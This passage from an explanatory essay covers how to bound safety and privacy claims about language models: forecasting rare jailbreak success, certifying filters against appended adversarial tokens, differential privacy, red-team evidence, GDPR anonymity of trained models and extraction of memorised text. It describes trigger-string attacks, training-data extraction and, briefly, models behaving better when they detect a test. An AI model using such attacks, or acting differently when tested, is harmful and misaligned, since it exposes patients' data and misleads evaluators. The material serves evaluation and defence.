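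An attacker can defeat even a perfectly independent test, because the limit applies only to the average over the tested distribution. Suppose a model reveals any secret when the prompt contains one particular string of ten random words. Testers who choose prompts at random will practically never include that string, and they will correctly report a very low failure rate, but an attacker who knows the string will succeed every time. A clean result on one distribution places no limit on the failure rate under another, unless testers have some reason to connect the two. Ordinary users' messages can also differ from test prompts. When Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar collection with 9,089 real user messages, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the messages.

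Testers can cover known attacks by listing them and running each one many times. Kher and colleagues start with a prior distribution for each prompt's failure rate and update it after every reply, which also gives a distribution for the worst prompt on the list. Suppose the list has 100 attacks, the prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the model withstands each attack all 50 times it is run. The median estimate of the failure rate is then about 1.3 per cent for any one attack but about 9 per cent for the worst of the 100. A less pessimistic prior would lower both figures, but 5,000 replies without a failure would still be weaker evidence about the worst attack than about the average one.

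### Forecasting the worst prompt

A prompt that fails once may still have a small chance of working, and this chance is more informative than a single refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, and they use the highest values in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger deployment.

The method comes from extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score follows a straight line once the scores are high enough:

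log(share of prompts scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability they expect towards zero by a constant factor.

In an invented example, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has at least 1 in 10,000. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −13.8 and −9.2, so this tenfold step in rarity multiplies the logarithm by two thirds. Applying the same factor for two more tenfold steps gives −6.1 and −4.1. One prompt in 10,000 is therefore forecast to elicit the behaviour at least 0.2 per cent of the time, and one in 100,000 at least 1.7 per cent of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

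Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on prompts about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests to write 100,000 prompts for each substance. For each prompt, they computed the probability that the tested model would reply with one fixed sentence of harmful instructions. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the model, whereas estimating it by sampling might take thousands of replies. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

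The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure 72 per cent of the time. Some misses were far larger, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the true figure in 34 per cent of cases, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures the developer. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve, underestimated it in 72 per cent of cases. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error in that experiment was only a factor of about 1.5.

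A forecast based on ten prompts can change a lot with another sample. It also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the model's replies, so the method can forecast how well a known style of attack will work on a larger scale, but not how well a new one will.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Forecasting whole replies requires good estimates of small probabilities. Liu, Didier and colleagues note in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) that measuring a probability of about 1 in 100,000 by direct sampling may take a million replies to a single prompt.

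Importance sampling needs fewer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, sampled from the altered model, and gave each harmful reply x the weight

P(x | original model) / P(x | altered model)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failing reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that the estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the chance of failure when the prompt is reworded. For one harmful request, Phi-4 had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of giving a harmful reply, but a plain rewording raised the chance to 1.5 in 1,000.

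Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model. Their program generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they are to turn harmful, which it estimates from the model's internal activity. It copies replies in rare groups, drops some from common groups, and adjusts the replies' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the replies. If the grouping is poor, though, most runs may still give zero and a few may give an estimate that is much too high.

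These two methods estimate the risk for one prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead estimate how often a random prompt makes a given token the model's most likely output. They used models with one to four layers and tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about four billion random prompts, then limited each method they tested to the equivalent of about 65,000 prompts. Some methods searched for prompts that triggered the token and reweighted the results, while others extrapolated from the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The search methods tended to do better, and both kinds beat random sampling.

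On the same test, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no prompt that produced them. The leading extrapolation method tended to overestimate the probabilities. Their own method was less biased than the extrapolation method, but its errors varied more from token to token. For a safety claim, overestimating is usually the safer mistake, because a reader can easily take a zero for proof of safety.

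### Certificates

A certificate proves something about every member of a precisely defined set. *BEAVER* (2025) describes a program that does this for all the replies to one prompt, though each new prompt needs a separate proof. The program explores the tree of possible replies and keeps a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a reply has a given property. If it has found bad replies with a total probability of 2 per cent, and branches with a total probability of 5 per cent remain unexplored, the true probability of a bad reply must be between 2 and 7 per cent. Further exploration can only narrow that range.

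*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) supports a claim about every prompt in a set. Its method, erase-and-check, defends against attackers who add a string of tokens to a harmful request to make the model comply. Before a prompt reaches the model, a program runs a safety filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to a limit, such as 20 tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the program blocks the prompt.

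If an attacker has added at most 20 tokens to the end of a request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. This proves that if the filter flags the original, the program blocks every prompt that consists of the original plus up to 20 more tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ such endings, and the program covers them all with 21 checks per prompt.

With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified 92 per cent of a set of harmful requests, because the filter flagged that share without any additions. The program wrongly blocked 3 per cent of harmless prompts. The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere:

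| Where the attacker can add tokens | Approximate checks for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20, anywhere | 2,000 |
| Two such blocks, anywhere | Millions |
| Up to 20 single tokens, anywhere | More than 10²⁰ |

The certificate does not cover attacks that reword the request, since the filter may miss the new wording. It also covers only the filter's verdict, not the model's reply.

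### Limiting what one record can teach

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, restricts how a model is trained but does not limit what an attacker can do. For neural networks, developers usually cap how much any one record can change the weights in each training step, then add random noise to the step.

Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

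P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference to the model. Larger values give weaker guarantees.

Suppose the hospital trains its assistant this way, with each letter as one record, and only one letter contains Anna Lind's eight-digit patient number. An assistant trained without that letter has a 1 in 100 million chance of guessing the number in one attempt. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including the letter can raise the chance to at most 2.7 in 100 million, plus δ. If δ is 1 in 100,000, it is so much larger than the first term that the limit is about 1 in 100,000. Raising ε to 10 would increase the multiplier e^ε from 2.7 to about 22,000.

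The definition mentions only the trained model, but it covers whatever anybody does with the model afterwards. Let f be any later procedure, such as a million prompts, a probe or a fine-tuning run, and let T be the outcomes in which it reveals the number. The trained models for which f ends in T form a set. Since the inequality holds for every set of models, it holds for this one:

P[f(A(D)) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × P[f(A(D′)) ∈ T] + δ

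If f involves chance, the same argument works for each fixed series of random draws, and averaging over the draws gives the result. Mathematicians call this immunity to post-processing. It holds as long as f does not go back to the training data. Even if the hospital published the weights, no attack would weaken the guarantee, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

This claim does cover every elicitation, but it compares the model with one that never saw the letter. If somebody pastes the letter into a prompt, both models will repeat the number and the guarantee still holds. Both may also reveal the penicillin allergy if a letter about Anna Lind's sister mentions it. If the patient number appears in five letters, the multiplier rises from e^ε to e^(5ε), which is about 148 when ε is 1, and the δ term also grows. The guarantee is of little use for hazardous knowledge, because thousands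 of documents teach the same biology.

The noise also makes models less accurate. Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, in 2025. Its privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2, with each stretch of 1,024 tokens counted as a record. Google said the model's abilities were comparable to those of models trained without differential privacy about five years earlier.

### Retraining without the data

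Exact retraining means deleting the data and repeating the training from a point before the model trained on them. The new weights depend only on the data that remain, so no prompt, probe or fine-tuning run can recover anything that only the deleted data contained. This guarantee needs no noise and can cover a whole collection of documents.

The developer must find every copy of the material and everything derived from it. If the old assistant wrote summaries of the letters and the hospital trains the new one on those summaries, the new one may learn Anna Lind's number from them. The new model may also infer a deleted fact from other documents, or repeat it from a prompt. Copies of the old weights still contain whatever they contained before. Outsiders cannot easily tell from the new weights what the model was trained on, so they also have to trust the developer's training records.

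### Filtering out a subject

A developer can try to keep a model from learning a whole subject by removing the relevant documents before training. If the filter caught every document that taught the subject, directly or indirectly, filtering would support as strong a claim as exact retraining. In biology, much of what a weapon-maker needs also appears in ordinary textbooks, so no filter is guaranteed to catch everything, and the evidence for filtering is therefore experimental.

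In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to use fine-tuning to restore the biological knowledge their filtered models lacked. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities, and the filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

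These figures support a claim only about attackers with a similar budget and data. Someone with more of either may succeed, and a larger model may infer more from the data left after filtering. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example when a search tool supplied it. Filtering can keep knowledge out of the weights, but a developer who gives the model web access also has to control what it can find there.

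### What should a failed search change?

For refusals and dangerous capabilities, developers mostly have to rely on the fact that skilled people tried to break the model and failed. Bayes' rule shows how much this should count. Let H be the hypothesis that an expert could find a universal jailbreak for the model within a week. After a search fails,

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(search fails | H) / P(search fails | not H)

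Suppose a regulator starts out thinking there is a 90 per cent chance that a jailbreak of this kind exists, or odds of 9 to 1, because experts have broken most earlier systems. A red team then spends a week on the model and finds nothing. If such a jailbreak existed, the team had an 80 per cent chance of finding it and a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If none existed, the team was certain to find nothing. The odds therefore fall to 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 to 1, and the regulator should still think there is a 64 per cent chance that such a jailbreak exists.

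The 80 per cent figure needs its own evidence. Kaur recommends a positive control, which means running the same kind of search on a model with a known weakness to see how often the search finds it. If a team finds such weaknesses only 10 per cent of the time, a search that finds nothing would lower the regulator's 90 per cent only to 89. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable models, but almost none report the result. Even a good control can mislead if the real model behaves better when it detects a test.

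The chance of missing a dangerous capability also depends on how far the model is past the threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a mathematical model of this. If the tests have a constant sensitivity r and the AI is a distance g past the threshold, the probability that testers fail to notice is e^(−rg). A clean result is therefore better evidence against the AI being far past the threshold than against it being slightly past.

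A method that breaks almost every model is a poor test of whether a model is dangerous or acceptable. Kaur gives the example of a search that succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. When this search fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop by a factor of only 1.5. If it succeeded against only 10 per cent of acceptable models, a failure would reduce those odds by a factor of 9.

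A test that finds a failure can still support a claim that a model's failure rate is low. Suppose the rate is either 1 or 0.5 per cent. In a test of 520 prompts, the model would fail about five times on average at the higher rate and about three times at the lower. By Kaur's formula, exactly one failure favours the lower rate by nearly 7 to 1, and no failures favours it by nearly 14 to 1.

If an expert sends a thousand prompts, each based on the last reply, testers must also count them as one search. A second search counts in full only if another team starts from scratch, and even then the two teams may use some of the same methods and miss the same weakness.

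Kaur bases the amount of evidence required on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If the regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should approve release only when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If H is what would make this model unsafe, the odds start at 9 to 1 and each failed search divides them by five, so approval takes five independent failed searches. Those searches would justify much less confidence that the model is safe against an attacker who has a year, because a team that has only a week will usually miss a jailbreak that takes months to find.

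## What are "means reasonably likely to be used" in data protection law?

A developer who makes a safety claim has to choose which attackers the claim covers. European legislators faced a similar choice in 1995, when they decided which data their privacy rules should protect.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. All other information is anonymous, and the GDPR does not apply to it. If a hospital's model contains personal data, the hospital needs a legal ground for keeping and using the model, and patients have rights over their data in it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not stop the hospital from copying, selling or publishing it.

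With unlimited time and money, an investigator could trace almost any detail about a patient back to that person. Recital 26, one of the explanatory notes that precede the GDPR's articles, therefore limits the test for whether a person is identifiable to "all the means reasonably likely to be used", whether by the controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) or by someone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost, time and the available technology. A claim that data is anonymous must therefore hold for every means reasonably likely to be used, but not for every conceivable one.

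### Whose means count?

The recital does not specify who "someone else" might be. The Court of Justice of the European Union has answered that question in stages. Three of its judgments underlie the *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the national data protection authorities.

In *Breyer* (2016), a German politician objected to federal websites storing their visitors' internet addresses. The addresses changed from one connection to the next, and only the internet provider knew which customer had used which address. The Court held that one party does not have to hold all the information needed to identify somebody. The addresses could be personal data for the government too if it could legally access the provider's records, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The Court excluded means that the law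 prohibits and means that take so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification is insignificant.

*OC v Commission* (2024) concerned a press release from the EU's anti-fraud office about a scientist suspected of misusing a research grant. The release left out her name but included details such as her nationality. The Court pointed out that press releases are meant for journalists, some of whom are much better at research than an average person, so their abilities counted. The law sets no conditions on who must be able to identify the person.

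In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), an EU agency that deals with failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court refused to treat such coded data as personal "in all cases and for every person", according to an article in the National Law Review. Whether the data is personal depends on whether the particular recipient could identify the commenters. The agency still should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, because that duty arose when it collected the comments, and it knew then who had written them.

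The same file can therefore be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. An engineer who asks whether a set of weights is anonymous also needs to specify which organisation holds them.

### When is a language model anonymous?

In 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB whether a model trained on personal data always falls outside the definition of personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answers no. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and if somebody can extract them with means reasonably likely to be used, the model is not anonymous. National authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

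A model can't be anonymous, whatever its test results, if its developer designed it to imitate a particular person's voice or to answer questions about people in its training data. The hospital assistant that tells nurses about Anna Lind's penicillin allergy is one example.

For other models, paragraph 43 of the opinion sets two conditions. The likelihood that somebody extracts personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains such data through queries, "intentionally or not". Both conditions must hold "for any data subject", meaning any person whose data the developer used in training.

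"Any" here means "every", so the conditions fail if a model has memorised even one person's record, however low its average leak rate. Similarly, under the 2026 guidelines, an ordinary dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it. Both are worst-case scoring over people. Because the conditions also cover accidents, the elicitation set includes prompts from people who are not attackers. For example, a doctor who asks for a sample letter and receives a real one has obtained personal data by accident.

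Under the condition about direct extraction, a developer cannot rely on refusals and output filters alone. The EDPB notes that these may make leaks through queries less likely without protecting against somebody who can access the model itself. It also accepts that authorities may reach different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use. An unknown number of people can attack a public model with an unknown range of methods, so its developer may have to test it more thoroughly.

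The opinion lists several kinds of attack that a developer might test, including trying to make the model repeat its training data and trying to work out whether a given person's data were in it. It then warns that a model's passing these tests can only be evidence that it resists the attacks they covered. This is the asymmetry between witnesses and failed searches. Authorities should therefore also look at how the developer chose and filtered the training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and who tested the model and how, though none of these is conclusive by itself.

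### Which means can a controller leave out?

The EDPB adopted its draft guidelines on 7 July 2026. They cover anonymisation in general, not only AI, and update an opinion from 2014. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), the public could comment until 30 October. No final version had appeared by early December, so the details may still change.

The draft confirms that the likelihood of identification does not have to be zero. Following the Court, it explains that a means might not count because it is impossible, takes disproportionate effort, or is forbidden by law. It then makes the last two reasons harder to rely on.

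The effort needed to re-identify someone depends partly on whom one can hire. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company wants to share data with a business partner that lacks the skill to re-identify anyone. The partner could easily pay a specialist to do it, so the technique still counts as a means reasonably likely to be used. The EDPB adds that most documented techniques already run on ordinary hardware, and that AI agents will probably reduce the time and cost further. A controller's claim is therefore weak if it relies on the attacker's lack of skill.

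The EDPB also cautions controllers against arguing that nobody would want to identify these people, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because identification may happen by accident or under outside pressure. A controller may, however, weigh the value of the data to the person who would identify someone against the cost and risk of doing so. In practice this allows some argument about motive, but the controller has to base it on something that others can check. For example, a politician's medical record is worth more to a newspaper than most people's, whatever any particular editor intends.

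A means of identifying people that the law prohibits normally doesn't count as reasonably likely to be used, because people are assumed to obey the law. Evidence of a concrete risk can rebut this assumption, for example if nobody enforces the prohibition, if people gain from breaking it, or if people have broken it before in similar cases. The EDPB gives the example of a media company that shares data with a public authority and keeps the key on poorly protected servers. The data are anonymous for the authority, which is bound by the law, but not for foreign hackers who could intercept the data and break into the servers, especially as there have been earlier break-ins. A ban in a contract carries less weight than one in law, and should only supplement technical protection.

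Data correctly judged anonymous can become personal again as techniques improve and more information becomes available. This happens when the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant. The EDPB recommends that controllers repeat the assessment periodically and leave a safety margin.

### The contextual and simplified approaches

Under the contextual approach, a controller assesses the access, knowledge and resources of each relevant entity. Depending on the case, these entities may include rogue employees, neighbours, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and criminals. This approach follows the legal standard closely, but a controller who overlooks an entity's abilities may wrongly conclude that the data are anonymous.

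Under the simplified approach, the controller ignores the differences between entities and, in effect, imagines a single attacker with everybody's access, knowledge and resources. This is stricter than checking the entities one at a time, because this attacker can combine a file that only one person holds with a fact that only another person knows. Data that pass this test are anonymous, while data that fail may still be anonymous under the contextual approach, which the controller can apply next.

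Both approaches use the same three criteria. The data should contain no record that is unique to one person, nobody should be able to link the data to other data about the same person, and nobody should be able to draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person from the data. The last criterion matters most for language models, which normally contain no separate records. The EDPB mentions prompting a model with additional information to get it to reveal something new about a person.

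An inference is meaningful only if it depends on the data and could affect the person's rights or interests. Someone may infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but the statement is not personal data about Connor. When nobody can trace how an inference was made, the EDPB suggests making a second version of the data without the person's records and trying the same inference on both. If the inference works only on the version that includes the records, it relied on them. For a language model, the equivalent of the second version is a comparison model trained without the person's records.

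The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. In another of the EDPB's examples, someone estimates the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation and gets one right, but this does not count because they cannot tell which one. By the same reasoning, a user who happens to get Anna Lind's patient number by requesting random numbers has not identified her.

### The legal test as a bounded claim

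Let i be a person whose data the developer used in training, j a relevant entity, and Mⱼ the means that j is reasonably likely to use, including help from others. A model is anonymous for all the relevant entities if

for every i, every j and every e ∈ Mⱼ: P(j obtains personal data about i | e) is insignificant

This has the same form as the template for bounded claims. Mⱼ replaces the limits on content, access and cost, and "insignificant" replaces ε. The simplified approach replaces the separate sets Mⱼ with one larger set of everything all the entities could do together.

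The most important difference from the earlier template is that Mⱼ depends on what people are likely to do as well as on what they could do. The EDPB tells controllers to assess how likely a whole chain of steps is, including the transfer of the data to somebody who can use them. The size of the audience therefore matters. Suppose one user in a million would try a certain attack and succeed. The chance that any of 500 hospital employees would do so is about 1 in 2,000, but if ten million people download the model, about ten of them would.

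### One hospital model, two verdicts

Suppose the hospital trains a second model to turn doctors' notes into draft letters. It trains the model on 40,000 discharge letters, all more than 20 years old, after removing names and patient numbers. The model is designed to write new letters rather than supply facts about former patients, so its design alone does not rule out anonymity.

Before destroying the old letters, the hospital attacks its own model. Nearly every attack fails, even with full access to the weights. But when the testers paste in the first page of an old letter and ask for the rest, the model reproduces diagnoses from the second page for 12 patients. A comparison model trained without those 12 letters does not. The hospital then destroys its copies of the letters, but the patients still have theirs at home.

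The model fails under the simplified approach because an attacker with both the model and a first page can learn a patient's diagnosis. The hospital therefore uses the contextual approach and asks who has both.

| | Model kept inside the hospital | Weights released to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model? | Doctors, two administrators and perhaps a hacker | Anyone |
| Who among them has a first page without the second? | Almost nobody | Some relatives, former partners and others |
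| What restrains them? | Access controls, logs and the law | A licence, which is only a contract |
| What if a better attack appears? | The hospital can withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Verdict | Probably anonymous | Personal data |

The "probably" in the last row depends on two judgements, one of which concerns theft. The EDPB describes a research institute whose patient data might leak despite strong security. The institute concludes that people who know the patients are extremely unlikely to receive the data. The hospital can make the same argument if its security is good.

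The other judgement concerns the first pages. Chatzitheodorou (2026) warns in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping relatives from receiving a genetic dataset does not stop somebody else from using the relatives' genetic information to identify a person in it. Likewise, staff may still come across families' letters even if the families cannot use the model. A returning patient might bring in half of an old letter, and a doctor might paste it into the tool. The hospital has to show that this will hardly ever happen, or stop the tool from continuing old letters.

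Once the model is released, the attack takes an evening. Karl Berg's former wife has kept the first page of his letter from the hospital. She downloads the model, pastes in the page and asks for ten continuations. If all ten give the same psychiatric diagnosis, date and dose, she has good reason to believe them. The only technical skill she needs is running the model, and she could pay someone to do that.

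The two columns have the same weights and the same working prompt, and differ only in the people. The hospital can't rely on the attack failing for 39,988 of the 40,000 patients, because the likelihood must be insignificant for each of them.

The weights can become personal data for the hospital too. On the EDPB's reading of *EDPS v SRB*, if an organisation is reasonably likely to pass data to somebody, and cannot rule out that the recipient has the means to identify a person, the data are personal for that transfer and indirectly personal for the organisation. If the hospital published the weights, it would therefore be publishing health data, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The hospital might have published the comparison model instead, but it would first have had to attack that model with all the other letters, because a model that has not seen those 12 might memorise others.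 The hospital has destroyed its copies of the letters, so it can no longer run that test.

### Where the law departs from the template

No court or regulator has set a numerical threshold for "insignificant". The hospital can report that its attack worked for 12 patients out of 40,000, but it cannot look up whether a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing one patient would be acceptable. Without a fixed threshold, an authority can be stricter about psychiatric records than about shoe sizes, but two authorities can also disagree about the same test report without either having made a mistake.

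The law is clearer about who has to prove compliance. The GDPR's accountability principle puts that burden on the controller. The EDPB's 2024 opinion says an authority may find that a developer has breached this principle if, after examining the developer's documents, it cannot confirm that effective measures made the model anonymous. So a controller that finds no witness may still be found in breach, while a researcher with the same result can leave the question open.

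Critics of a controller also have something to prove. The 2026 draft states that outsiders cannot use the simplified approach to establish that data are personal and that the controller is breaking the law. A researcher who shows that some imaginable attacker could extract Karl Berg's diagnosis has refuted only the very broad claim that no imaginable attacker could. To refute the hospital's legal claim while the model stays inside the hospital, the researcher would need to connect the attack to someone reasonably likely to have both the model and the page.

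### Does a model store personal data at all?

Unlike the EDPB, the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, so merely keeping one is not processing under the GDPR. Training breaks text into tokens and leaves behind statistical relationships between them. In the authority's view, these fragments do not point to a particular person in the way that an IP address does. It also doubted that extraction attacks were a means reasonably likely to be used.

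Under the Hamburg authority's view, developers still had to follow the GDPR when they trained a model on personal data, and so did anyone whose system put personal data into a model or got them out. A patient could make demands about those inputs and outputs, but could not demand that a hospital remove a diagnosis from the model's weights.

The argument from tokens is the weaker part of the position. A compressed patient register contains no readable names either, but it is not anonymous. The EDPB made a similar point in the opinion it adopted five months later, which states that information can relate to a person even if it is encoded so that the connection is not apparent. In experiments, short prompts have also led some models to reproduce long passages of training text, which shows that these models store more than general patterns. Judges face much the same question in copyright cases.

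The argument about extraction is stronger because it applies Recital 26 instead of avoiding it. Many models probably hold facts about private individuals that nobody could retrieve with reasonable effort. But this has to be shown for each model and each group of users, and the hospital's two verdicts show why one answer can't cover all language models.

### Should the answer depend on who holds the data?

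Privacy groups object to the relative test. In *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, warns against interpreting the test too broadly. It argues that coded data often remain realistically identifiable because organisations share, combine and add to datasets. A company that looks only at its own abilities may then treat data as anonymous even though its partners could easily identify the people in them.

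Supporters of the test reply that an absolute standard would not help those people either. *Context Is Not a Loophole* argues that if lawful anonymisation becomes too unattractive, controllers will keep using personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. The companion essay *Anonymisation After SRB* supports the EDPB's contextual approach but argues that it is too burdensome in practice.

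EDRi's concern is strongest when data are likely to reach other parties, and the draft guidelines partly address it by taking into account chains of recipients, hired help and criminals. Whether they go far enough depends on how honestly controllers list the relevant entities, and controllers have an obvious interest in keeping those lists short.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a relative test to the definition of personal data, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the wording quoted in IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It also would not become personal for that entity "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

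Under that last proposed rule, the hospital could argue that the weights were anonymous when it published them if its own staff could not identify anyone from the model. It could argue this even though Karl Berg's former wife could use the weights to learn his diagnosis. The GDPR would probably not apply to her either, since it does not cover what individuals do in purely personal or household matters. The EDPB's current reading avoids this gap by treating the release itself as a transfer of personal data.

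The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, criticised the new definition. The article in the National Law Review defends it as consistent with the Court's long-standing approach. The member states sided with the critics. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that it keeps the existing definition. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) adds that new wording would clarify when someone is identifiable. An earlier Council working paper had proposed moving part of Recital 26 into a new article, which would give the phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" more legal weight.

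None of this is law yet, so the 2016 to 2025 judgments and the existing recital still apply. The Council and the European Parliament cannot start negotiating until the Parliament has agreed its own position, which it had not done when the Council announced its position.

### The motivated intruder

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's wording when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, recommends a more concrete test from a 2012 code of practice. The test is whether a "motivated intruder" could identify somebody in the data, starting without any prior knowledge of that person. The intruder is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. In the basic version of the test, the intruder has no specialist skills such as hacking, has no special equipment and will not commit crimes.

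The motivated intruder test specifies one attacker, whereas the EDPB requires organisations to consider a list. It also assumes that the intruder has a motive, so organisations don't have to argue about whether one exists. An organisation can run the test by giving the data to a suitable person and seeing whether they identify anyone before a deadline. This gives the organisation a definite result to report, and a person who succeeds can attest that identification is possible. The EDPB's contextual approach is more complete but harder to carry out, because an organisation can't hire people to represent every relevant entity.

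The basic intruder is weaker than many of those on the EDPB's list, which includes criminals and intelligence agencies, and weaker than the business partner who hires a specialist. The basic intruder also lacks prior knowledge. Given the hospital's released model for a week, such an intruder would have no first pages to paste in and might well find nothing, while Karl Berg's former wife would need only an evening. The UK regulator addresses these gaps in its guidance by telling organisations to also consider relatives, colleagues and others who already know something about the person, and to assume a more capable intruder when the data are especially attractive.

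## When does a model contain a copyrighted text?

Judges disagree about whether a model stores songs, books and photographs, just as data protection authorities disagree about whether it stores personal data. If a chatbot outputs a page of a novel, that output may infringe the author's copyright. Some authors and publishers also argue that the model was already a copy of the page before anybody asked for it. Nobody can settle this by inspecting the model, because even developers usually can't say which weights hold which text.

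If the model is a copy, its developer infringes copyright just by making it, unless a defence applies, and anyone who copies the weights makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper (2026) explain in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that this would be true even if the model never printed the text. Plaintiffs have asked courts to order whole models destroyed. Lemley, a law professor, formerly represented AI companies, including Meta. Cooper, a computer scientist, helped write all the studies of memorised books described below.

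### Measuring memorisation

A model has memorised a passage if training has made that exact passage unusually probable. Extraction means getting the model to output it. A successful extraction shows that the model has memorised the passage, as long as the prompt didn't supply the text.

In the older test, called discoverable extraction, researchers take a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and give the model the first half. The model continues the text by greedy decoding. If its continuation matches the second half exactly, the passage counts as extractable.

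This test can miss passages that the model would readily produce for an ordinary user. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B. Greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens right, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. Greedy decoding picked the most likely token instead, and the rest of the text went wrong. When each token was sampled from the 40 most likely, the model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing all 50 tokens correctly.

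Hayes and colleagues therefore ask how many attempts an extraction takes. A passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts with the same opening have a probability of at least p of producing the exact continuation at least once. If one attempt succeeds with probability p_z, the formula for repeated sampling shows that this requires

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z)

In the Pythia example, p_z is 0.162. Four attempts give a slightly better than even chance of success, and 14 give at least a 90 per cent chance. Researchers with access to the model's probabilities can calculate p_z without making any attempts, by multiplying the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens.

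Hayes and colleagues leave n and p open because a developer might accept a risk for a stock phrase but not for a phone number. The result applies to one opening and one way of sampling, whatever values the tester chooses, so a passage that fails the test may still come out after a longer opening. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the definition to models that need not generate text from left to right.

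### Which books have models memorised?

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books, using a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character. A passage counted as extracted if the model had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of continuing its first half with the exact second half. The table shows how much of two novels the second halves of extracted passages cover when the required probability is raised to three higher levels. All three models in the table were trained on both novels.

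| Model | Book | At least 1% chance | At least 10% | At least 50% |
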